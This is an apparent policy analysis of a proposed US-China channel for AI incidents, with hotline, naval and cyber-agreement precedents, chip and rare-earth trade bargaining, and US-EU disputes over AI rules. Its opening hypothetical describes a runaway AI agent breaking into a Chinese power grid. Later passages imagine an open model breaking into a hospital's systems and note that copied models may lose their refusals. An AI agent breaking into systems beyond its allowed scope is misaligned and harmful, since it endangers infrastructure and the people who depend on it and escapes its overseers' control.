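A government that had ordered the attack would also deny it, so the denial alone carries little weight. Details that China can check are more persuasive. Its engineers can confirm that the activity stopped at 03.20 and that the listed accounts exist. A state that wanted to keep its access would be reluctant to hand over a list that China could use to remove it. Each detail makes the claim of an accident more believable, but also reveals information to China.

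The United States would fear disclosing the software flaw that the agent used. If the flaw is new, a message that helped China repair its grid would also give Chinese intelligence a way into every other network running that software, including American ones. The log would also show how capable the model is, and the company would fear lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. A sensible first message would describe only the traces, and a later one would disclose the flaw once the manufacturer had a fix ready.

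China would fear confirming which systems the agent had reached, how long it went unnoticed and which sensor caught it, so China's first reply should not have to describe any damage. It could acknowledge the message, ask the company to preserve its records and state that China will hold off on any response while it checks.

With the roles reversed, Beijing would have to admit that one of its companies had lost control of a model, and might prefer to decide who was to blame at home first. The open models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download pose another problem. If someone in a third country ran one of these and it broke into an American hospital's systems, China would have given no order, would hold no logs and could not switch the agent off. According to EconoTimes, Bessent described alerts about incidents involving a country's own models. That could mean models built in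 the country or models running there, and China would have to send an alert about the hospital only under the first reading.

### The Chinese cargo ship

A week before the summit, CNN reported a different kind of AI mistake, which had almost led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, American intelligence wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo, and officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

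These later stories repeat CNN's, so they do not corroborate it. According to Huxiu, the Pentagon declined to comment and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter, so the incident remains officially unconfirmed. Neither government has connected the incident to the channel, according to Huxiu's commentary, but some people have inferred from the timing that it was the reason for the channel. A summary printed above the commentary calls it the direct cause.

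If CNN's account is right, the channel as Bessent describes it would probably not have helped. The Americans did not know an AI had misled them, so they had no incident to report. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but a real smuggler would then have had time to hide the cargo. A second analyst caught the mistake by reading the report again.

### The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963

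During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The Soviet embassy relied on a telegraph company's messenger to collect its cables, according to Lawfare. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, and it entered service on 30 August. Each side wrote in its own language over a teleprinter line, which left time to think and avoided mistakes by interpreters under pressure. Operators tested the line every hour.

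The memorandum reserved the line for "time of emergency", which defines the trigger no better than the 2026 texts do. That vagueness did little harm, because a president or premier can send a message without anyone's permission. A written threshold would be more useful to officials on an AI incident desk, who would need permission.

The hotline's most relevant success came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Soviet officers could see the aircraft but could not tell why they were there. A message about a runaway AI agent would likewise explain activity that the other side could see but not interpret. However, Johnson knew his pilots' orders, and a government may not know what an agent will do next.

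The 1963 memorandum also had an annex listing the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the number of machines at each end. The link was running 71 days after the signing. By 5 December 2026, 71 days after the White House announced the AI channel, there had been no announcement about its equipment or staff. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 1963 negotiators had settled the technical questions before the signing.

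Washington and Moscow added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987 for more routine messages. The centres operate around the clock and send formatted notices of events such as missile launches and treaty inspections. Al-Sayed sees merit in copying the format because drafting a standard notice would force governments to think through technical and organisational questions. But a government already has the information it reports about its own missiles. She argues that a centre for AI is pointless unless states also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable.

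### The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely and sometimes collided. Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* twice in two days in 1967. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It is binding and sets a short list of rules for captains and pilots, who must not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships, or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Ships watching a formation must keep clear of it. Each side gives several days' notice of exercises that could endanger shipping.

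Naval attachés exchange reports after an incident, and officers from both navies meet every year to review the complaints. Naval historians generally credit the arrangement with making dangerous encounters rarer. It continued through the worst years of the late Cold War, partly because sailors on both sides shared a professional interest in avoiding deadly accidents.

The AI channel has no counterpart to the list of rules, so it would pass on news of an accident without requiring anyone to prevent one. An equivalent rule might forbid companies to test attacking agents on internet-connected machines, or require such agents to include an identifying marker in their traffic, much as ships use agreed signals. With such a marker, engineers at the grid operator could have recognised a test at 02.30 without waiting for a message.

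The naval agreement also had no rules for submerged submarines, where secrecy mattered most. In 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the American carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Intelligence agencies' cyber operations would probably stay outside any AI rules because they also depend on secrecy.

### Lines that China did not answer

The United States and China have had crisis lines for years. Their presidents gained a direct link in 1998, and their defence ministries in 2008. The record is poor:

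- In May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.
- In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan. For hours the US ambassador could not get Chinese officials to return his calls.
- In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. China later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

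The obstacle in each of these cases was China's reluctance to talk, not the equipment. Chinese officials below the top hesitate to speak before the leadership has decided what happened. Beijing also withholds contact to show anger, and some Chinese strategists think crisis lines encourage the United States to take more risks near China's coast. An AI channel would face the same three problems. He Lifeng's seat on the Politburo might help with the first, if his staff could reach him at night.

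One remedy is to make the first message useful even if nobody replies. In the power grid example, China's engineers could use the list of accounts and addresses whether or not a Chinese official was willing to talk. A written notice suits this better than a telephone call, provided someone passes it to the engineers.

Military contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023 (Carnegie Endowment 2023). A year later, the United States still had no permanent line to China on nuclear weapons issues, according to *Pursuing A Missile Pre-Launch Notification Agreement with China* (Maloney 2024). At the September 2026 summit, the two militaries committed to agreeing quickly on a memorandum about preventing crises and communicating during them. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed this commitment after its eight numbered results, separately from the AI channel, and did not describe the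 memorandum's contents. A memorandum that named officers with authority to answer during the first hours of a crisis would fix the main fault of the older lines. The governments would still have to decide which line to use when an AI agent enters a military network.

### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

The closest precedent for the AI channel is an agreement on hacking that Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015, eleven years before the White House announced the channel. China made that agreement under threat of sanctions. In May 2014 American prosecutors had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies such as US Steel and Westinghouse, and China had suspended a joint cyber working group in protest. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the Treasury to freeze the assets of foreigners who stole trade secrets by hacking. At the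 end of August, weeks before Xi's state visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals. Xi then sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member in charge of domestic security, to Washington for urgent talks.

Both governments then published the central promise. The White House wrote that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Obama kept the sanctions available and said the question now was whether words would be "followed by actions".

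The promise did not cover spying for national security, so each government could still break into the other's ministries without violating it. It also did not cover the recent theft of personnel records on more than 21 million people from a US government agency, which American officials attributed to China. The clause on intent made violations hard to prove, because an accuser had to show both who had taken the material and why they wanted it.

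The presidents also agreed that each country would give timely answers when the other asked for help with malicious cyber activity, and would investigate cybercrime coming from its own territory. Ministers would review this work twice a year. Officials would use a hotline for disputes over requests that had stalled, which gave it a clearer purpose than the 2026 channel has.

US and Chinese ministers met in December 2015 and twice in 2016. The Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017. At that meeting, the two sides promised to keep using the hotline for urgent cases, including significant cybersecurity incidents. The new dialogue then lapsed. The governments have published no record of how often they used the hotline, so outsiders cannot tell whether it settled any dispute.

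The evidence on the thefts is better. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups that it linked to China. These groups were active in more than 60 networks in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But CrowdStrike, another security company, reported attempts against seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first one day after the presidents spoke.

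FireEye's figures also show that the decline began in mid-2014, about a year before the agreement. That leaves room for several explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Intrusions stayed low in the months after it | It cannot explain the first year of decline |
| American pressure | The decline began soon after the indictments of May 2014 | Other pressures on the hackers were growing at the same time |
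| Xi's reforms of the army and campaign against corruption | Both reduced officers' freedom to hack for private profit | They do not explain why China made a public promise |
| Better concealment | Work moved from the army to the more skilled Ministry of State Security | Outsiders cannot count intrusions that nobody detects |

FireEye cited the reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and American pressure as factors in the fall. Xi was already bringing army hackers under tighter control, the indictments and the threat of sanctions made careless theft riskier, and the agreement let him present restraint as a concession. The agreement probably helped keep the numbers down for a year or two, but the data do not support crediting it with the whole fall.

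American officials later accused China of breaking its 2015 commitment. In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. The following month prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said the men had worked with the Ministry of State Security. The Justice Department called this a violation of the commitment. China denied the charges. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so Beijing had less reason to expect a reward for restraint or to fear more sanctions.

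The dispute over theft has since reached AI models. According to Huxiu, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distillation on 8 September 2026. Distillation means training a model on the answers of someone else's model. China's foreign ministry rejected the accusation. The 2015 promise would apply only if the Chinese government had knowingly supported the companies and if copying a model's answers counted as theft of intellectual property. Bessent proposed the incident channel twelve days after the accusation.

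## Chips, rare earths and tariffs in the US-China talks

In a single round of talks in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's goods, extended a truce in their trade war and set up their AI dialogue. For four years before that, they had restricted each other's access to advanced chips and to the metals that industry needs. Each has eased some of these restrictions in return for the other doing the same. But no public document from either government shows them trading an AI safety commitment for access to chips.

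AI and trade can still be connected in looser ways. The same officials may handle both without trading concessions on one for concessions on the other, or moves on the two may happen to come close together. Timing is the weakest evidence of a bargain, though commentators often treat it as proof.

### From the first chip controls to the H20

In October 2022 the Biden administration cut off most sales to China of the chips used to train large AI models and the machines needed to make them. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, responded with slightly slower versions for the Chinese market. A year later the administration restricted those too. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an American trade law firm, described the new rules as closing loopholes. Nvidia then designed the H20 chip to stay under the new limits.

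At first the United States would not negotiate over its export controls. After visiting Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had refused a Chinese request to ease them, because the United States did not negotiate on national security.

China's best means of retaliation was its control of metal supplies. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that go into the magnets in cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use. In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington put some 140 Chinese companies on its export blacklist. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China extended the licence requirement to seven rare earths and the magnets that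 contain them.

Days later the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China without a licence. The company could not deliver about $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose up to $8 billion in the next, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

The two governments met in Geneva in May 2025 and paused most of the new tariffs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal states that the United States would suspend a 34 per cent tariff for 90 days and keep a 10 per cent tariff. Magnets from China still arrived slowly, so Washington halted sales of chip-design software to China. In London in June, negotiators agreed that China would approve rare earth licences and the United States would lift its countermeasures. In early July American firms were free to sell the software again, and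 on 14 July Nvidia announced that it would get licences for its H20 chips.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the administration had put the H20 "in the trade deal with the magnets". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had told Congress a month earlier that there was no exchange of chips for rare earths, now said the Americans had bargained with the H20 in Geneva and London. No published text from those talks mentions the chip, and both men had a reason to call it a trade, since critics in Congress wanted to know what the country had received in return. The exchange is likely but unproven. Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the H20. Within weeks, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible hidden access to the chips, and officials discouraged companies from buying them.

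### The Busan truce

The truce nearly collapsed that autumn. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it, a change known as the affiliates rule. On 9 October China announced rare earth controls that would apply to foreign factories using tiny amounts of Chinese material. China would also review, case by case, exports for making advanced chips or for developing AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff.

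He and Xi Jinping settled the dispute in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, after their negotiators had worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the deal lists these among the main commitments:

| Subject | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspend the controls of 9 October | Suspend the affiliates rule for one year from 10 November 2025 |
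| Metals | Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | No matching item |
| Tariffs | Suspend retaliatory tariffs announced since 4 March 2025 | Cut the fentanyl tariffs by 10 percentage points and keep the higher "reciprocal" tariffs suspended until 10 November 2026 |
| Shipping | Remove its retaliation against the American measures | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for one year |
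| Companies and farms | End investigations of American chip companies, and buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | Extend some tariff exemptions |

China's Commerce Ministry also announced that the United States would suspend the affiliates rule and that China would suspend its own October controls. This makes Busan the best-documented case of the two powers trading one export control for another. The deal did not include access to AI chips, and the American list has no item on AI safety. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had talked about chips, though not about Nvidia's newest line, Blackwell.

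The White House claimed a broader concession on metals than China had announced. It said the general licences effectively removed every control China had imposed since 2023, but China had suspended only the October measures. The shortages continued. In May 2026 China had to promise again to address American concerns about supplies of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit.

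### The H200 decision

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. He said that Xi had responded positively but did not name anything China would do in return. The decision took effect as a US regulation on 15 January 2026. It covers the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, according to a summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export control office.

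The conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), protect American buyers and national security. Shipments of a product such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau may not exceed half of the maker's shipments to customers in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The conditions do not require Chinese buyers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities, or the Chinese government to promise anything about them. A licence could in principle include such a requirement, which would be the most direct way to tie chip sales to AI safety.

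Washington later cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in total. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that an American trade official counted very few deliveries by July and that Chinese customs was still blocking the chips in September.

China objected to the terms as well as to the controls behind them. According to Fudan University, sending the chips through the United States for testing raised fears that someone might tamper with them or install a back door. Accepting the payment to the US government would also have meant recognising American authority over the supply chain. Beijing had an industrial motive too, since Chinese chips already made up more than 41 per cent of domestic shipments in 2025. An offer of H200s may therefore be worth less to China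 than American officials assume.

### What the Americans said about chips in Beijing

Before the May 2026 summit, the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, expected China to ask for lower tariffs and looser export controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". Some later reports misrepresented this as a claim that nobody had discussed them. Trump first told reporters that the issue "didn't come up", then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and overtake the United States.

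These remarks suggest that the administration was willing to negotiate over older chips but not its most advanced ones. Trump and Xi set a similar limit when they created a Board of Trade to manage commerce in "non-sensitive goods". In interview highlights published by his office, the USTR, Greer gave aircraft, soybeans, energy and medical devices as examples of what the United States wanted to sell. Advanced chips are plainly sensitive, so China would have to raise any complaint about them elsewhere.

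The summit did not slow enforcement. On 31 May, two weeks after Trump left Beijing, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned firms, even those outside China. The requirement dated from 2023, so the guidance only clarified an existing rule, but Chinese companies with data centres in Southeast Asia could read it as a warning.

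### The accusations of model copying

The United States can stop chips at a port, but a Chinese company can distil an American model over the internet by sending it millions of questions through paid accounts and training its own model on the answers. Developers commonly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model in breach of the competitor's terms of use.

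In April 2026, three weeks before the Beijing summit, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of copying AI models in "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also warned that copying can strip out the limits built into the original. This makes copying a safety issue too, because a copied model may keep a dangerous skill but lose the training that made the original refuse to use it.

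On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency issued a more detailed joint advisory, which described Chinese developers buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them across teams and sending requests by several routes to get around bans. The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Beijing had promised in 2015 not to "knowingly support" commercial hacking. The agencies did not quite accuse it of breaking that promise, because awareness is a weaker charge than support.

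China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and, in the same reply, asked for more cooperation on AI. The Commerce Ministry was harsher. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, it defended distillation as a neutral method that American firms also use and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li complain that the advisory contained no evidence. Outsiders cannot inspect the account records, but OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations about use of their own models earlier in the year, so the agencies are not the only source of the charge.

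Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026) warned that the advisory could complicate the coming summit. Trade and AI negotiators met on schedule twelve days later.

### The September arrangement

The talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September produced ten results, according to China's Commerce Ministry. Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US* (2026) reports that each country will cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, and that about 90 per cent of the products will drop to the ordinary rate that members of the World Trade Organization charge each other. The United States will lower duties on toys, home appliances and kitchen products, and China will lower them on farm goods, medical devices and coal. The cuts start once both governments complete their domestic procedures.

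The negotiators also extended the Busan truce, which China calls the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Bessent said they had discussed whether to attempt "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also complained that China was meeting its soybean target but falling short on other farm products. AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the tariff cuts cover "non-sensitive goods", so the tariff arrangement again left out chips.

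The Commerce Ministry also says that the AI dialogue falls "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", led by Vice Premier He Lifeng for China and Bessent for the United States, and that they have already held the first session. The Board of Trade belongs to the same mechanism. Xinhua's list of the summit's eight results does not mention chips. It has trade and the AI dialogue as separate items, fifth and seventh, and does not present either as a concession made in exchange for the other.

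### The November rule

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted chip exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites CNN's report of this volume test. The rule also contains the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, and formally cancels a Biden-era licensing scheme that the administration had stopped enforcing in 2025. According to Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*, Lutnick gets wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. He could also use it to relax the rule for a favoured buyer without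 rewriting it.

The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). Bessent's department therefore drafted a new chip restriction while he led the AI dialogue with China.

The rule's timing has at least two explanations. Reuters notes that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology before meeting Xi, which would make the rule a bargaining move. But the Commerce Department was under pressure at home over reports that it had let smugglers bring Nvidia chips into China, and Bessent had challenged Lutnick at a White House meeting earlier that month. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response,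 which suggests that they had not cleared the rule with Beijing.

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power. The Board of Trade had first met by video six days earlier, and Trump used his opening remarks to ask for more farm purchases.

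### Exchange, shared negotiators or coincidence

| Episode | Best description | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| London, June and July 2025: design software and rare earths | Explicit exchange | Each government announced that it would lift its restrictions |
| July 2025: the H20 and magnets | Probable exchange | Remarks by Lutnick and Bessent, but no published term |
| Busan, October 2025: affiliates rule and rare earth controls | Explicit exchange | Both governments published the suspensions |
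| December 2025: the H200 | American decision | No Chinese commitment in return |
| September 2026: tariffs and the AI dialogue | Same negotiators | China's Commerce Ministry put both under one mechanism |
| September 2026: copying accusations and the AI dialogue | Coincidence in time | No document connects them |
| November 2026: the data-centre rule and Shenzhen | Coincidence in time, possibly pressure | Treasury helped write the rule, but nobody published a demand |

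In the explicit exchanges, both sides gave up controls they had recently imposed. Such trades are easy to arrange because each government can reverse its own order and check within weeks whether the other has done the same. An AI safety commitment is harder to trade because neither side could easily judge how many chips a promise to test models for biological risks is worth, or whether the other was carrying out the tests properly.

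Private understandings are still possible. A negotiator may hint, without leaving a record, that a friendly AI dialogue would help the tariff talks. Assigning both subjects to He and Bessent makes such hints easier, but it does not show that either man made one.

### The case for linking AI to trade

Supporters of linkage point out that AI talks alone offer few concessions to exchange. The United States might want China to restrict the release of dangerous open models, but has little to offer within AI safety that would compensate Chinese companies. Adding tariffs and chips to the talks widens the range of possible deals. Trade penalties could also support a rule that each government would be tempted to break in secret. Suppose cheating on a limit to AI training were worth 2 points to a government and the other side would detect one breach in four. To deter cheating, a trade penalty would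 have to cause a loss of more than 8 points.

There is some evidence that pressure on one issue can win concessions on another. China made its 2015 promise on commercial hacking under threat of sanctions, and it suspended the October 2025 rare earth controls in return for American concessions. Fudan University calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks, since a Chinese official can see whether an H200 has arrived but not whether an American laboratory has become more careful.

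Chips are hard to trade for safety promises, though, because an H200 works for years after delivery. If China broke a promise, the United States could withhold only future chips. China's threats to withhold magnets are stronger because supplies run out within months. Computing rented from a data centre in Malaysia would give the United States more leverage than chips do, because the operator can cut off a customer the same day. Washington gained more control over such rentals under the November rule and could offer licences for them in return for safety tests, although no American official has publicly proposed this.

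A chip deal could also defeat its own purpose, because more computing power would let Chinese developers train the larger models that the safety commitment was supposed to restrain.

### The case for keeping them apart

MacCarthy and Schonander, who want each government to act on its own judgement, reject any deal in which the United States would offer better chips in exchange for China restraining its open models. Chris McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, agrees that safety talks should exclude the controls, and thinks that even escalating them would not rule out cooperation on safety. The agreement is notable because McGuire is a hawk and the other two advocate dialogue, although he also has an interest in keeping the controls from being bargained away.

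A government angry about trade may stop talking about safety. China has suspended talks in other fields over separate disputes. It halted military and climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and nuclear arms control talks in July 2024, over American arms sales to the island. Suspending these talks sent a message because both sides had an interest in the subjects and stood to lose from the suspension.

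Linking AI to trade can also damage trust while the talks continue. If American experts warned that a Chinese model could help someone build a weapon, Chinese officials might suspect the warning was a pretext for the next export control. They could cite the copying advisory, which presented distillation as a security threat as well as a commercial wrong.

### What happened to the dialogue after each restriction

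If trade disputes regularly stopped the AI talks, contacts should have broken off after new restrictions. Contacts should have followed chip concessions if the concessions gave China a reason to talk.

| New restriction or accusation | AI contact that followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: the United States tightens its chip controls | Biden and Xi agree to start AI talks a month later |
| 14 May 2024: Biden raises tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips | The Geneva AI talks take place the same day, but no second round follows |
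| December 2024: American blacklist and Chinese ban on metal exports | None before Biden leaves office |
| April 2025: H20 restriction and rare earth licences | No AI dialogue was active |
| 9 October 2025: China's wider rare earth controls | Trump and Xi name AI as an area for cooperation three weeks later |
| April 2026: Kratsios's copying accusation | The presidents agree on a dialogue three weeks later |
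| 31 May 2026: guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | The first session takes place in September |
| 8 September 2026: joint copying advisory | The first session takes place twelve days later |
| 16 November 2026: data-centre rule | The presidents discuss AI three days later, but by early December neither government has reported the promised session |

Restrictions did not usually stop the two sides from meeting. The November session is the most likely exception, but no public evidence shows that the rule delayed it. No second round followed Geneva, but an American election and a new president explain that at least as well as the tariffs do. Chip restrictions did harm the substance of the 2024 meeting, because China used part of it to complain about them.

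The concessions on chips did not start talks either. Neither the release of the H20 in July 2025 nor the H200 decision that December led to an AI dialogue. Governments began to plan one in the spring of 2026, after Claude Mythos had shown that a new model could threaten software security. Shared alarm seems to have mattered more than chip policy, although the Busan truce probably helped by allowing the presidents to visit each other.

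The record is a weak test of both arguments because neither government has had to concede much in the dialogue. China gave up nothing by attending in September 2026, so cancelling would have gained it little and spoiled a state visit. If the talks led to restrictions on Chinese models or gave foreign inspectors access to American companies' secrets, either government would have more reason to use the talks as leverage.

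The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the officials who must extend it also lead the AI dialogue. If Bessent and He fail to extend the truce, they could face new tariffs and a halt in rare earth shipments in the weeks when they were supposed to be working on AI. The incident channel would be easier to protect from this than the dialogue. It could have permanent staff outside the trade ministries and a standing instruction to answer regardless of the state of the tariff talks.

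## The US-EU dispute over AI rules and trade

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to companies anywhere that sell AI systems in the EU, so American developers that sell there have to follow rules that Congress never passed. From 2021 to 2024 the United States and the EU tried to narrow their differences through technical work. Since 2025 American officials have threatened tariffs over European digital laws, mostly laws other than the AI Act. The EU postponed major parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but it had strong reasons of its own for the delay.

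### The Trade and Technology Council

The EU and the United States set up the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021 to cooperate on AI, chips and 6G networks, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM. The council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) gave expert groups three tasks: agreeing on the meaning of key terms, cooperating on technical standards and tools, and tracking risks, partly through data on AI incidents. Without shared terms, a developer may have to run two sets of tests because a European regulator and an American customer mean different things by "robustness".

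The roadmap acknowledged that the US and EU might disagree about how much to regulate and how much to leave to voluntary measures. It also specified that a planned collection of testing methods would not limit either side's regulators.

According to the European Commission, the experts first produced a list of 65 terms, with European and American interpretations as well as shared definitions. They updated it for the council's sixth ministerial meeting, in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. In USTR's *U.S-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the ministers also announced a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI safety institute on benchmarks, risks and future trends. They did not announce a finished risk tracker or collection of testing methods.

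The Leuven meeting was the council's last. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, counts the council among the transatlantic efforts that ended in failure "after reams of meetings". That is harsh on the terminology work, which did what it set out to do. But the council never tried to settle whether AI developers should have legal duties, the question on which the two sides differed most.

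### American objections and the trade deal of 2025

The Trump administration treats many European digital rules as barriers to trade. Vice President JD Vance criticised them at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the final statement. Later that month, the White House threatened tariffs in a memorandum over digital taxes and fines on American companies.

American officials have focused on two laws that are not specifically about AI. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) bars the largest platforms from favouring their own services, among other things, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content. The DMA still matters to AI companies because it can affect, for example, whether a rival's AI assistant gets the same access to an Android phone as Google's own.

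Washington has also objected directly to the AI Act. In April 2025 Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose a planned code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission published the code that July anyway.

In the same month, Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal at Trump's golf course in Turnberry, Scotland. The European Commission published the text, *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025), on 21 August. The United States would keep its tariff on most European goods at 15 per cent, and the EU would remove its tariffs on American industrial goods. The German Marshall Fund (2025), another Washington think tank, points out that the framework is not legally binding.

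AI appears in the joint statement only as a product. The EU said it intends to spend at least $40 billion on American AI chips for its computing centres. It also plans to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The $40 billion is closer to a forecast than a promise, because the Commission cannot order private data centres to buy chips.

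On digital rules, both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU promised not to charge network usage fees, which would make large online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. The EU also promised to address American concerns about its laws on deforestation, carbon border charges and corporate sustainability. The negotiators named those laws but not the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA, which suggests that they had not agreed to soften the AI Act. But because nobody defined "unjustified", Washington can still argue that the AI Act is one of the barriers the EU promised to address.

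### Tariff threats after the deal

In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened European companies with fees or restrictions on their services in the United States. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that the office named SAP, DHL and Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models, among others. By April 2026, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was discussing the EU's Digital Markets Act with the European Commission, "really for the first time ever", as ITIF quotes him.

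The trade deal nearly collapsed for other reasons. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that some of the 2025 tariffs were illegal, and Trump announced new ones. The European Parliament's negotiators then suspended their work on the deal, as Euronews (2026) reported. The EU ratified it in late June. A day later, according to Stan (2026), Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on any country that taxes American companies' digital services.

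*US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some US lawmakers asked Trump in July to open a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own shopping and hotel services in search results and restricting how app developers could tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) reports Greer's complaint that the EU's fines on Google now exceeded 2 per cent of the EU budget, more than many member states contribute.

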